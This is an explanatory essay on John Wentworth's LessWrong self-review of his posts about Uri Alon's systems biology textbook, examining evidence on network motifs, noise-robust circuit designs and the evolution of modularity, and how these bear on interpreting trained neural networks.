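# John Wentworth's self-review of his writing on Uri Alon's "Design Principles of Biological Circuits"

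## The textbook, the two posts and what the self-review says

John Wentworth's self-review is a short comment he posted on 10 January 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. It reviews two posts he wrote there in November 2019 about a biology textbook. He argues that the posts belong together and support the general claim that evolution and training tend to produce systems whose internal parts match the structure of their surroundings, so people have a fair chance of understanding those systems. Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

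The textbook is *An Introduction to Systems Biology: Design Principles of Biological Circuits*, by Uri Alon, a systems biologist at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel. Systems biologists study the way many molecules or cells act together. A "biological circuit" is a set of genes, proteins or cells that switch one another on and off in a definite pattern, like the components of an electronic circuit. Alon's main message is that "biological systems contain an inherent simplicity", as he writes in his introduction.

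The first edition touched on the evolution of modularity only in its epilogue. A physicist who reviewed it for Physics Today, in *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, wished that evolution had its own chapter and thought a second edition might have enough concrete material for one. The second edition came out in August 2019, and its fifteenth and last chapter is on that subject.

Wentworth wrote two posts on the new edition. "Book Review: Design Principles of Biological Circuits" (the book review) appeared on 5 November 2019 and covers chapters 1 to 12. "Evolution of Modularity" (the modularity post) followed on 14 November and covers the last chapter. He did not write up chapters 13 or 14. LessWrong's archive for that month lists a reading time of twelve minutes for the book review and two minutes for the modularity post (LessWrong, 2019). The book review has the highest score of any post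 in that archive, and the modularity post has the third highest.

### The circuit the engineer would not analyse

The book review opens with a talk that Wentworth had heard almost a decade earlier. The speaker, a synthetic biologist, had used a genetic algorithm to design an electronic circuit. A genetic algorithm imitates evolution by scoring a population of candidate designs, throwing out the poor ones, copying the good ones with random changes, and repeating the cycle for many generations, so nobody chooses the layout. The biologist took a printout of the winning circuit to a colleague in electrical engineering and asked what it did. The colleague refused to analyse it, "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans".

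The biologist saw this refusal as a small example of biology's root problem. On this view, evolution builds organisms out of random mutations and connects their parts arbitrarily. Researchers can take an organism apart, look at the pieces and simulate the whole, but they would have no grounds to expect any deeper understanding.

Wentworth used to argue that nobody should expect intelligible structure inside organisms, deep neural networks (programs that learn their abilities from data), or anything else that no one had designed to be understood. He changed his mind over the next few years, and he names Alon's book as one major reason. Alon shows that a handful of small wiring patterns recur throughout real biological networks, and that only a few circuit designs can perform certain tasks reliably in a noisy cell. Wentworth took this as evidence that organisms are human-understandable, meaning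 that they have an internal structure people can describe compactly and reason with.

He grants that the engineer was right to call the circuit a "big, opaque mess". If he is right, the biologist's mistake was to generalize from that circuit to living things. But that was a natural step, since random variation and selection produced both the circuit and the bacterium. Why should people be able to understand the bacterium but not the circuit?

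The modularity post addresses that question. Modularity is the division of a system into parts with many connections inside each part and few between parts. For example, the spokes, rim and hub of a bicycle wheel all pull on one another, but the wheel meets the frame only at the axle, so a rider can replace it without changing the rest of the bicycle. Wentworth reports that organisms are modular at many scales, from proteins to organs, but that the products of genetic algorithms usually are not. He attributes the difference to the fact that the demands on an organism keep changing but draw on the same sub-tasks. Simulated evolution also produces modular circuits when experimenters vary its goals in that way. He concludes that "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment".

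### The 2019 Review

LessWrong's members review posts each year once the posts are at least a year old. The round for 2019 had two weeks of nominations, a month of written reviews, and then a vote from 12 to 26 January 2021. A post needed two nominations and one written review to reach the ballot. Authors could review their own work, and several did.

In *2019 Review*, the moderators Raymond Arnold and Oliver Habryka (2021) report that 88 people voted on 116 posts. The moderators gave more weight to the 61 voters who had earned at least 1,000 karma, the points members get when others vote for their contributions. They wanted the review to show what the community thought of its own writing, to reward authors, and to pick essays for a printed book. Habryka saw little correlation between the results and the scores posts had received when new, and took this as a sign that the vote added information.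 The high early scores of the two posts on Alon are therefore weak evidence of how they fared in the vote.

Neither post is among the top fifteen that Arnold and Habryka list, where Wentworth's best result was fifth place, for an essay on combining skills. Both posts were still printed in *The Engines of Cognition*, a set of four small volumes called Trust, Modularity, Incentives and Failure. Ben Pace's *Book Launch* (2021) lists the book review as the first essay in the Modularity volume and the modularity post as the eighth of fourteen. Pace, who led the project, explains that apart from a few small additions, the essays came from the most highly upvoted posts in the review. LessWrong advertises the set as holding over 50 essays, which is close to half the number of posts on the ballot, so inclusion probably means that the two posts finished in the upper half.

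Wentworth posted his self-review as a comment on the modularity post, two days before the voting opened. In it he covers both posts, calling the book review "the companion post" and describing what each contributes to a single argument. He does not seem to have written a separate one for the book review. LessWrong's archive lists one review under each post, and the one under the book review appears to be by another member. That member recommends the post to people who want to know what structure neural networks might have and how comprehensible it is likely to be, saying that biology is a good place to start looking.

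### Two premises and a corollary

Wentworth calls the material in the two posts one seed of a worldview toward which he had moved a good deal further during the past year. Two ideas, he writes, unify that worldview, and a third follows from them:

- **Premise 1.** The universe has a simplifying structure. It "abstracts well", which implies a particular kind of modularity.
- **Premise 2.** Goal-oriented systems tend to evolve a modular structure that reflects the structure of the universe.
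- **Corollary.** Goal-oriented systems will therefore tend to evolve similar modular structures, which reflect the relevant parts of their environments.

Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of a system that keeps the information relevant to things far away from it and drops the rest. For example, a traffic jam on a ring road consists of hundreds of cars, each with a position and a speed. Someone across town who is deciding when to leave for the airport only needs to know that the delay is forty minutes, and a complete list of the cars' positions would hardly improve the decision. Saying that the universe abstracts well means that, for most of it, short summaries contain nearly everything that matters at a distance.

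The self-review gives no argument for the step from there to modularity, but most of one follows from the definitions. If a short summary of a region is enough to predict its effects elsewhere, then little information passes between the region and the rest of the world, however much goes on inside it. This fits the definition of a module as a part with many internal connections and few connections to other parts.

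Premise 1 is the broadest of the three claims and the one Wentworth supports least. The evidence in the two posts is about cells and simulated circuits, and is not directly relevant to whether the universe as a whole abstracts well. He instead refers readers to his other posts on the theme, including "What is Abstraction?" and "Alignment by Default".

Wentworth supports the second premise with two findings from the modularity post, that biological systems are quite modular and that circuits in simulated evolution develop modules that mirror how the environment varies. The second finding matters more, because a biologist could accept that organisms have modules and still think the modules are unrelated to the outside world. Only the simulations provide evidence that modules match the environment, and they used small logic circuits, which are a much narrower category than "goal-oriented systems".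 Wentworth applies that phrase to organisms, machine-learning algorithms and learning in the human brain, so "evolve" in his premise has to cover training and learning as well as natural selection.

Wentworth uses the corollary to address the engineer's complaint, inferring from it that organisms and trained neural networks are likely to have modular internals that people can interpret. Modularity alone would not make them interpretable, because a system could divide neatly into parts that are each baffling. The inference works only if the parts correspond to things for which people already have concepts. Including the human brain in the argument supports this correspondence. If the brain is also a goal-oriented system that learned from the same universe, human concepts should divide the world in roughly the same places as the modules of a bacterium or a network.

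Wentworth adds in brackets that he means interpretable at least "by humans familiar with the environment in which the organism/ML system evolved". An example from the book review shows why he needs this qualification. The gut bacterium *E. coli* switches on its machinery for digesting lactose only when it finds plenty of lactose and not much glucose, the sugar it prefers. This rule makes sense to a reader who knows which sugars the bacterium meets and which it does better on, but the two conditions would seem arbitrary to a reader who knew only the wiring. The qualification is reasonable, but it allows a defender of the corollary to answer any failure to make sense of a network by saying that researchers do not yet know its environment well enough. Wentworth doesn't specify in the self-review how much familiarity should be enough.

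His evidence for the corollary comes from biology and machine learning. For biology, he relies on the book review, and so on Alon's case that the insides of cells are interpretable. For machine learning, he says in one sentence that researchers find considerable modularity in trained networks and that direct inspection turns up many features people recognise. This evidence supports the claim that such systems are interpretable, but gives little support to the claim that *different* systems arrive at similar modules, since that would require comparing one system with another.

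Wentworth acknowledges that the view needs a more formal and general model, ideally one that makes testable predictions. He suggests checking how far different systems learn similar features, and whether the features inside neural networks meet the conditions a theory of abstraction would set. He also wants a model that researchers can use to look for structures that reflect the environment. Gasarch (2022), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, made a blunter version of the same complaint about the AI essays in the printed set as a whole. In *Review of The Engines of Cognition*, he wanted their authors to stop talking and try their ideas out.

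### What was new in 2021

Much of the self-review restates what Wentworth had written fourteen months earlier. The book review's thesis is that humans can understand organisms, and the modularity post closes with the second premise as applied to living things. Wentworth had already mentioned neural networks in 2019, but only to admit that he used to think they were as opaque as organisms.

The first premise is the main addition. In the modularity post, Wentworth explained the modules inside an organism by the modules in its environment, but took the environment's modularity for granted. In the self-review, he attributes it to the universe abstracting well. Because that reason is not specific to biology, he can extend the conclusion to anything that learns or evolves. The claim of convergence is also new. A reader of the 2019 posts could conclude that every organism has some readable structure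 of its own. By 2021, Wentworth expected a bacterium, a brain and a neural network to share some of that structure wherever the same parts of the world matter to them.

Wentworth had been looking for something like this. In the comments on the book review, a reader asked whether he meant only that biology can be understood with enough effort, or that it has a particular type of structure. He replied that the post made no claim about the type. He believed there was one but did not know what it was, and he thought finding it was equivalent to working out a formal account of abstraction.

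## Are evolved circuits understandable to people?

Several readers of the book review asked Wentworth what he was claiming. One pointed out that selection keeps whatever is useful, so a biologist should expect most parts of an organism to do something even if the whole is a mess. Wentworth agreed, but said this mattered to him mainly as a precondition for his own claim. A reader with a background in reverse engineering asked whether he meant only that people can understand biology with enough effort, and thought that claim was a bit trivial.

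Wentworth claims that people can understand evolved circuits, though he has heard honest arguments against this. He describes what an opaque organism would be like. The shortest computer program that reproduced its behaviour would be too long to fit in a human brain. Because nobody could shorten the program, a printout would look like thousands of pages of random noise, with no pattern to find however hard anyone looked.

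He called this version of the argument simple and "not-particularly-useful", and another of his examples shows one reason. He lists pseudorandom number generators among the systems that people have some theoretical reason to consider opaque. But such a generator is a short program, even though its output looks patternless. Understanding a system therefore requires a short description that people can reason with.

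### Patterns in a bacterial network

Wentworth's statistical evidence comes from *E. coli*. The bacterium has about 4,500 genes for proteins and about 300 transcription factors, which are proteins that respond to particular conditions by switching genes on or off. For example, many situations can activate the factor that signals starvation, and the cell responds to all of them through that one factor. Some transcription factors control the genes for other transcription factors, so biologists can draw the system as a network of arrows.

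*Lecture 5* (2009), a set of course notes on Alon's book, explains that changing a single letter of DNA can create or destroy a connection in this network, and that every such change occurs many times a day in a large bacterial population. Mutation would soon scramble the connections if selection did not maintain them. Alon therefore looks for network motifs, small wiring patterns that are far more common in the real network than in comparable random networks.

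The simplest motif is a gene that regulates itself. Alon's map of *E. coli* has 519 connections between 424 nodes, each a gene or a group of genes that the cell reads together. If the connections were placed at random, each would have a 1 in 424 chance of ending at the node where it began, so we would expect 519/424, or about 1.2, self-regulating nodes. The standard deviation is roughly the square root of that, or 1.1. The real network has 40 self-regulating nodes, about 35 standard deviations more than chance predicts.

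A feed-forward loop has three nodes: X controls Y, and both X and Y control Z. There are about 424³ ways to assign nodes to the three roles, and each of the three arrows exists with probability 519/424². Multiplying the number of assignments by the probability that all three arrows exist gives (519/424)³, or roughly 1.2 cubed, which is 1.7. *Lecture 20*, from another university course, gives the general formula. A random network would be expected to have 1.7 ± 1.3 feed-forward loops, and the real network has 42. There are eight kinds of loop, depending on which arrows activate and which repress, and two kinds account for 80% of the total.

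Alon also explains what the motifs are good for. In 34 of the 40 self-regulating cases, the protein represses its own gene, which lets the cell make the protein at full speed and stop when there is enough. In an example in *Lecture 5*, self-repression lets the protein reach half its final level in about a fifth of the time it would otherwise take. Feed-forward loops can filter out brief signals. For example, *E. coli* switches on its genes for digesting the sugar arabinose only when two factors are both active, and one of them helps to switch on the other. If the first signal is brief, the second factor never builds up and the cell does not make the enzymes needlessly.

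The figure of 1.7 makes the feed-forward loops look more surprising than they are. In a real network, a few factors control very many genes, and these hubs produce some loops by chance. Biologists can allow for this by shuffling the connections while keeping the number of arrows into and out of each node the same. The shuffled networks have about 7 ± 3 loops, which reduces the excess from about 31 standard deviations to about 10, though that is still large.

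The usual tests treat each motif separately, as though the number of one had no effect on the number of another. Stivala and Lomi (2020), in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, instead fitted a statistical model that estimates the excess of several small structures at once. Feed-forward loops were still over-represented in *E. coli* and yeast. *Analysis of feedforward loops*, part of an online course on biological circuits, shows an excess in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* too.

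Another of Wentworth's observations holds up less well. He points out that bacterial networks contain almost no feedback loops apart from self-regulation, and says such loops are common in random networks. But more than 80% of the shuffled versions of the *E. coli* network have no feedback loops either, and Stivala and Lomi could explain the scarcity of three-node feedback loops by other features of the wiring.

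Biologists also disagree about whether selection favoured the motifs for what they do. Camas and Poyatos (2008), in *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, found that a transcription factor's tendency to form feed-forward loops depends on how many genes it controls. If two factors already share twenty target genes, a single mutation that connects one factor to the other would create twenty feed-forward loops at once. Only ten factors are at the top of the 42 feed-forward loops in the *E. coli* data, so the loops are not 42 independent solutions to a problem.

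Even an accidental motif would make the network easier to describe, but it is unclear how much of the network the motifs explain. The 42 feed-forward loops can contain at most 126 of the 519 connections. Alon's larger patterns cover much more, and over 70% of the nodes are connected to six dense regions in which many factors jointly control many genes. To understand one of these regions, a biologist would still need to know how each gene combines its inputs, which the map of arrows does not include.

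### Designs that tolerate noise

Wentworth's other main argument is that cells have to work despite noise, and that few designs can. For example, the number of receptors a cell has for detecting outside signals varies by chance. If a cell has 20% more receptors than average, a simple detector would measure a signal as 20% stronger than it is.

Many cells avoid this by using receptors that both activate and deactivate a signal molecule inside the cell, which looks wasteful. In the simplest version, receptors activate the molecule when something is bound to them and deactivate it when nothing is. Let R be the number of receptors, b the fraction that are bound, T the total amount of the signal molecule, and A the amount that is active. If k and q are the rates at which a single receptor activates and deactivates the molecule, then:

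dA/dt = k·R·b·(T − A) − q·R·(1 − b)·A

At steady state the two terms are equal. R appears in both, so it cancels:

A / (T − A) = k·b / (q·(1 − b))

The active share now depends on the outside signal, through b, but not on the number of receptors. Extra receptors only make the cell reach the steady state faster. This result requires the receptor to do both the activating and the deactivating. If a separate enzyme did the deactivating at a fixed rate, R would appear on only one side of the equation and would not cancel.

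Kinetic proofreading reduces errors by using extra energy and time, which also looks wasteful at first. A ribosome, the machine that reads RNA to build proteins, has to pick the right molecule from many similar ones. The right one binds more tightly, but at equilibrium perhaps 1% of the bound molecules are still wrong. After binding, the ribosome uses energy to drive a step that it cannot easily reverse, and then waits. Wrong molecules tend to fall off during the wait, and any molecule that falls off has to start again. If the wait removed 99% of the wrong molecules and few of the right ones, the error rate would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. The energy stops the system from drifting back to 1%. Immune cells use the same method to recognise their targets.

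The third design, integral feedback, returns a quantity to a fixed level after a disturbance. The body uses it to keep blood glucose near 5 millimolar. When glucose is too high, the beta cells of the pancreas slowly multiply and release more insulin, which makes other tissues use more glucose. When glucose is too low, beta cells slowly die off. The number of beta cells keeps changing until glucose returns to 5 millimolar, whatever the person has been eating. Engineers use the same principle in control systems.

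Wentworth concludes that the need to work robustly "forces the use of a handful of understandable structures". His best evidence that few designs are robust comes from Alon's chapter on how embryos lay out their bodies. Researchers ran a brute-force search for biologically plausible systems whose pattern stayed reliable when cells made too much or too little of a signal. They found such systems in only a few tiny regions of the search space, and all used a similar mechanism. For receptors and glucose, the book review mainly shows that one design works and simpler ones do not. It doesn't rule out more complicated designs that would also work.

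Even if there are few robust designs, people may not be able to understand them, because a problem's only solution could still be baffling. Wentworth relies on the examples to argue that people can. The trick in each is easy to follow once explained, and I-beams or arches would give an engineer similar confidence that bridges are understandable. But the examples may not be typical of biology.

### Which circuits get into the textbook

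A reader of the book review objected that Alon's examples are probably not typical. Alon can only explain mechanisms that biologists have worked out, so the opaque ones would never appear in his book. The reader's example was whatever in John von Neumann's brain allowed him to found the field of cellular automata (grids of simple cells that update by fixed rules), which a book about bacterial circuits might tell us little about.

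Wentworth accepted that this was a natural argument, but replied that until biology is finished, there will be systems nobody understands yet, and that this doesn't make them opaque. People can show that a system is understandable by understanding it, but they can never be certain that it is opaque. Failed attempts to understand it are some evidence that it is, depending on who tried and how hard. He added that he had declared many systems in several fields hopelessly opaque, and had later turned out to be wrong about most of them.

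This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the unexplained parts of biology must be opaque, but it is a weaker defence of the book as evidence. If biologists solve the easy circuits first, the solved ones will look simple whether or not the rest are, and a longer textbook would have the same problem. Wentworth's record of mistaken pessimism is some evidence, but it is an informal tally of systems that happened to interest him. He admitted that his arguments were indirect and that he had no formal account of what separates biological circuits from systems like pseudorandom number generators.

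A second reader said that the same bias exists inside each example. The map of *E. coli* contains only the connections that biologists have found, and loops and complicated connections are harder to find, so the map will look simpler than the cell. Wentworth's reply about unsolved systems does not address this. The main motifs remain highly significant even after researchers delete or rearrange a quarter of the connections at random, which partly answers the objection, but random changes do not test for the systematic gaps that worried the reader. The map has a known gap of this kind, because it covers only transcription factors acting on genes, while many of the bacterium's feedback loops work through later steps, such as interactions between proteins.

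A third reader questioned the comparison with random networks, because programmers call code "spaghetti" when its parts depend on one another in complicated ways, and such code is not random. This objection seems right to me about the motif counts, since a network could contain 42 feed-forward loops and still be tangled. Wentworth's better evidence is his observation that the bacterial network is mostly tree-shaped, with most genes controlled by at most one factor. This directly indicates low interdependence, at least in the part of the cell that the map covers.

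### Overwired genomes

Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, gives a reason to expect more tangled networks elsewhere. *Puzzles in modern biology. V. Why are genomes overwired?* (Frank, 2017) argues that the genomes of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and yeast) have far more connections than an engineer would choose. For example, hundreds of genetic variants affect a person's height, and many kinds of molecule influence whether a cell uses a given gene.

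Frank suggests three ways this could happen:

- **Accumulation.** A new molecule slightly changes the activity of some genes, with too little effect for selection to remove it. Many of these build up, and selection adjusts the rest of the genome to compensate. After that, removing them would do harm.
- **Averaging.** If a trait depends on the average of n independent influences, each with variance σ², the variance of the trait is σ²/n. Adding influences makes the trait more stable, so selection can favour adding them.
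- **Smoother learning.** When many connections each have a small effect, evolution can improve a trait in small steps and is less likely to get stuck. Frank thinks large artificial neural networks benefit from dense wiring for the same reason.

The second of these directly challenges Wentworth's argument from noise. Wentworth expects the need for robustness to push evolution toward a few clean designs. Averaging is also robust, but it works by combining many influences, none of which explains much by itself. A biologist could quickly understand the principle of averaging and still be unable to say what any particular connection is for.

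Frank cites Alon's work and agrees that many biological networks are simple. But he argues that in an overwired network, the familiar motifs are "enmeshed" in so many other connections that their effects are hard to trace. A biologist would learn much less from finding a feed-forward loop in such a network than from finding one in *E. coli*.

Frank's argument also suggests that *E. coli* is a favourable case for finding understandable circuits. Bacteria usually live in very large populations, where selection is good at removing slightly harmful changes, and extra DNA slows their reproduction. Animals have smaller populations and are slowed less by extra DNA. Wentworth reports that many of the bacterial motifs are also over-represented in the networks that control animal development and in networks of neurons. But if Frank is right, the motifs may explain less of what those networks do. However,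 his argument is mostly theoretical. He gives plausible causes of overwiring but does not measure how much of the wiring is surplus, and he acknowledges that biologists know too little about the details of these networks to test the idea that dense wiring makes evolution easier.

Frank later compared biological circuits with circuits produced by machine learning in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning. I* (2024), published in the journal Evolution in 2025. He starts with a network of 20 nodes connected sparsely and at random. He leaves the connections untrained and fits only a simple statistical model to the nodes' activity, which is enough to predict how a fluctuating input will change. Frank infers that the detailed wiring of a circuit may often have little to do with its function. If living cells use networks like this, a biologist who studied each connection closely would find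 no design in the wiring.

The same article contains an example that favours Wentworth, in which training that did not select for understandability produced a circuit that a person could understand and reuse. Frank trained a very small circuit, with two memory states and 12 adjustable parameters, to predict whether a fluctuating quantity would next go up or down. After 25,000 rounds of training, it did nearly as well as possible. Frank then worked out that one memory state tracked the previous input and the other tracked how fast the input had been changing. From this he designed a biochemical circuit, described by three short equations, that could do the same job in a cell. He writes that the design seems obvious in retrospect, but that he did not guess it until he had seen the trained circuit's solution.

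Size probably accounts for much of the difference. Frank says researchers can often reverse-engineer machine-learned circuits small enough to be good analogies for cell chemistry. But *Circuit design in biology and machine learning. II. Anomaly detection* (2024), the next article in the series, points out that most networks in machine learning are far larger than anything that could fit in a cell, so success with small networks is limited evidence about large ones. Frank also thinks biologists know little about the full range of life's circuits. Even in bacteria, they can often list the molecules in a circuit without knowing how it processes information.

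People may still be able to understand a large network without following every connection. Frank describes many biological systems as shaped like an hourglass, with many inputs passing through a narrow middle and then spreading out again. For example, cells break down many different nutrients into 12 common molecules and build most of their other molecules from those. Similarly, in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, about 90 sensory neurons feed into about 80 neurons in the middle, including a core of 10 to 15 highly connected ones, and these drive about 120 motor neurons. A biologist could learn a lot by studying the narrow middle, even if the wiring on either side were messy. This kind of understanding is closer to Wentworth's later idea of abstraction than to the claim in the book review, where the understandable units are the small circuits themselves.

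## Why evolved systems are modular

Wentworth's post *Evolution of Modularity* asks why organisms are modular when the products of genetic algorithms usually are not. In organisms, for example, a piece of one protein often keeps working after biologists attach it to another. Biologists can also swap a bacterium's receptors so that it follows a different chemical, or manipulate a few genes so that a fly grows legs in place of antennae.

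*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) explains why simulated evolution usually produces non-modular designs. These designs far outnumber modular ones and usually perform slightly better. Even a design that starts out modular soon loses its modules, because there is almost always a mutation that connects two modules and raises fitness. Real organisms are modular, so they must face some pressure that the usual simulations leave out.

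### Measuring modularity

Researchers usually measure modularity with a score called Q. A computer divides the network into groups of nodes and compares the share of connections inside the groups with the share we would expect by chance. For a network with L connections:

Q = Σ [ l/L − (k/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. For each group, l is the number of connections inside it and k is the number of connection ends attached to its nodes. The computer searches for the division with the highest Q.

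For example, suppose six nodes form two triangles joined by one connection, making 7 connections in total. Each triangle has l = 3 and k = 7, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, and Q is about 0.36. If all six nodes were in one group, Q would be 0.

A fairly high Q does not guarantee anything we would recognise as modules. A plain chain of six nodes, cut in the middle, scores 0.30. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, therefore use a normalised score:

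Qm = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

Q_rand is the average score of random networks whose nodes have the same numbers of connections as those in the measured network, and Q_max is the highest possible score. A typical random network scores 0. Both versions count connections without measuring how much the parts affect one another.

### Circuits with changing goals

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. One goal was to compute (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR is true when exactly one input is true. When this goal stayed fixed, evolution typically produced compact, tangled circuits. Kashtan and colleagues show one with 10 gates.

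Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between that function and (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z). These are modularly varying goals, meaning that the task changes repeatedly but every version is built from the same sub-tasks. The circuits now typically had three modules. Two computed the XORs, and the third combined the results with AND or OR, depending on the current goal. The modular example has 11 gates, one more than the non-modular one.

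Evolution also reached a perfect solution in fewer generations when the goal kept changing than when it was fixed. *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (2007) reports a larger speed-up for harder goals. For logic circuits, the speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time evolution needed under a fixed goal. So if one goal takes ten times as long as another when fixed, its speed-up is about five times as large (10^0.7 ≈ 5), and it takes only about twice as long under varying goals.

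The goals have to be related for this to work. When experimenters switch between random goals, evolution usually fails to find a good solution to any of them.

### Why shared sub-goals favour separate parts

Kashtan and colleagues explain the effect with a model small enough to solve by hand. The system has two inputs and two outputs, and four numbers describe how strongly each input affects each output:

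output 1 = a × input 1 + b × input 2
output 2 = c × input 1 + d × input 2

The system is modular if b and c are zero, so that each output depends only on its own input. Fitness depends mostly on producing the right outputs, with a small penalty proportional to a² + b² + c² + d².

- **Goal 1.** The inputs (1, 1) should give the outputs (1, 1). Any system with a + b = 1 and c + d = 1 achieves this. The cheapest sets all four numbers to ½, which makes the sum of squares 1. The modular system, with a = d = 1, has a sum of 2. Under this goal alone, the tangled system wins.
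- **Goal 2.** The inputs (1, −1) should give the outputs (1, −1), which requires a − b = 1 and c − d = −1. The cheapest solution has a = d = ½ and b = c = −½, which is also tangled.
- **Both goals.** If a + b = 1 and a − b = 1, then a = 1 and b = 0. In the same way, c = 0 and d = 1. The modular system is the only one that meets both goals.

A population that alternates between the goals moves towards the solutions of one and then the other, until it reaches the point where the two sets of solutions meet.

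The speed-up has the same cause. Under a fixed goal, a population quickly finds a system that works, but then improves slowly because many systems are almost equally good and only a small fitness penalty separates them. The second goal makes the fitness differences between these systems much larger. If the goals stop changing, the population slowly drifts back towards the non-modular solution.

### Do natural environments vary this way?

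Wentworth generalises from the circuits to organisms. Parts of an organism should be separate if the demands on them vary independently, and tangled if the demands never change. He takes three cases from Alon's book:

- **Chemotaxis.** Bacteria swim towards some chemicals and away from others. Different species need to follow different chemicals, with different trade-offs between speed and energy, and bacteria have separate components for sensing, processing and movement.
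- **Animal organs.** A new habitat may offer different food without changing how an animal has to breathe. Animals have a digestive tract and lungs, which can change separately.
- **Ribosomes.** The demands on a ribosome hardly vary at all. It has pieces, but most of them have no obvious function of their own.

The ribosome is the most informative of these examples, because fewer theories could explain missing modules than could explain why modules exist. Similarly, Parter and colleagues mention that every bacterium they studied needs energy in every habitat, and that the part of metabolism that supplies it is less modular than the parts that make amino acids or vitamins.

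The organs are weaker evidence, since animals might need them even in a world that never changed. For example, a cell that secretes stomach acid has to keep its potassium level steady, while a neuron signals by letting potassium out. A cell that did both would probably do each badly. Organs also differ from the modules in the simulations in how mutations affect them. Kashtan and Alon's mechanism requires mutations that can change one part without changing the others. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, from April 2026, distinguishes functional modularity, where separate units do separate jobs, from variational modularity, where most mutations affect only a few traits. The two often coincide, but different parts of the genome do not encode different organs.

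Wentworth admits that he hasn't seen quantitative evidence that natural environments vary modularly. Parter and colleagues, from Alon's group, had looked for some. They ranked the habitats of 117 bacterial species from the most constant (the inside of a host) to the most variable (soil), and measured the modularity of each species' metabolism. The correlation between variability and modularity was 0.63, but it fell to 0.24 after they corrected for network size. They also compared *E. coli*, which moves between the gut and the outside world, with its relative *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids. *E. coli* has separate pathways for making purines and the amino acid histidine, while *Buchnera*, which always has to make histidine for its host, has partly merged the two pathways.

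The overall correlation disappeared when Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis on 115 of the species with better data. The correlation was 0.31 with an early version of the database of metabolic reactions and −0.03 with the updated version. The updated networks had 59% more nodes on average, and species in the most constant habitats typically gained the most. Takemoto concludes that the earlier result was probably due to missing data.

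A real correlation would also have been hard to interpret. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* points out that bacteria with modular metabolism may adapt more easily and therefore spread to more habitats, in which case the modularity came before the variety of habitats. Both studies also ranked habitats by how much they vary, which is little evidence of whether the same sub-tasks keep recurring in new combinations. The bacterial data therefore do not supply the evidence that Wentworth was missing.

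### Mixed results from other simulations

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail to appear in other types of network. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated gene networks whose targets alternated as hosts and parasites evolved against each other. Modularity did not increase under any settings tested, even when only half of the relevant genes had to change.

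In 2022, a group that Wentworth mentored tried to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's other 2005 experiment, which used tiny neural networks. The networks did not become modular under either fixed or varying goals, across many mutation rates and population sizes. The group had simplified the method of choosing parents and had not repeated the logic-circuit experiment, so the failure does not refute the original results. But if varying goals explain modularity throughout biology, a small change in the selection method probably should not eliminate the effect.

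The group later suggested a reason for the failure. If the goal only alternates between the same two tasks, selection may favour a tangled network for one task that is a few mutations away from a tangled network for the other. Modules would help more when the population faces new combinations of sub-tasks.

*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, from December 2024, makes this explanation more plausible. When the environment switched between two states about every 30 generations, populations evolved towards genotypes from which many single mutations produced a different phenotype. This let them adapt quickly after each switch, and it does not require modules.

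### Connection costs

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, offer a simpler explanation based on the resources that connections use. An organism has to build and maintain them, and signals take time and energy to travel along them. If selection removes the connections an organism can do without, modules may be a by-product.

They tested this on neural networks with an eight-pixel "retina". Each network had to report whether there was an object on both the left half and the right half, and the task never changed. In one set of 50 trials, selection depended on performance alone. In the other, it also favoured networks with shorter connections, although this second criterion applied only a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations, the results were:

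| | Performance alone | Performance and connection costs |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both" became "either" | 65 | 3 |

The last row comes from further trials, which started with networks that already performed perfectly. Those that had evolved with connection costs adapted faster, so modules can help networks adapt to changing goals even if changing goals did not create the modules. In Clune and colleagues' experiments, connection costs in a fixed environment produced about as much modularity as varying goals did at their most effective, and the two together produced more than either alone.

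A reader raised this research in the comments on the modularity post. Wentworth replied that Alon mentions it briefly, but Wentworth doubted that connection costs were the main cause of modularity across so many different biological systems. He made an exception for the human brain, where he thought "the sanity checks pass".

The group he mentored in 2022 spelled out an objection of this kind. If connection costs explain modularity in general, connections should be costly almost everywhere that biologists find modules, but this doesn't seem true of signalling molecules in bacteria, for example. Clune and colleagues suggest some less obvious costs, such as the limited room for regulators near a gene and the delay that extra steps in a signalling pathway could add to an urgent response. But they leave these ideas for future work, and their best evidence comes from blood vessels and nervous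 systems. This fits Wentworth's view that costs matter a great deal in some systems, but it leaves open why the others are modular.

Biologists have proposed several other causes:

- **Gene duplication.** Copying a gene and its connections can create clusters without any selection for them.
- **Robustness.** Modules can stop a mutation or disturbance in one part from upsetting the others.
- **Specialisation.** A gene network may need several stable patterns of activity that share many of the same genes. Separate modules let it change one part of a pattern and keep the rest.
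- **Local extinction.** In *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, modular circuits evolved when related goals differed from place to place and local populations sometimes died out.

More than one of these could be true, and the main cause may differ between a brain and a bacterium.

### Parts that change when connected

Engineers who build circuits inside living cells have found that biological parts are often less independent than they look in a diagram. In *Modular Analysis and Design of Biological Circuits*, Grunberg and Del Vecchio describe several ways a part that works predictably on its own can behave differently when other parts are present.

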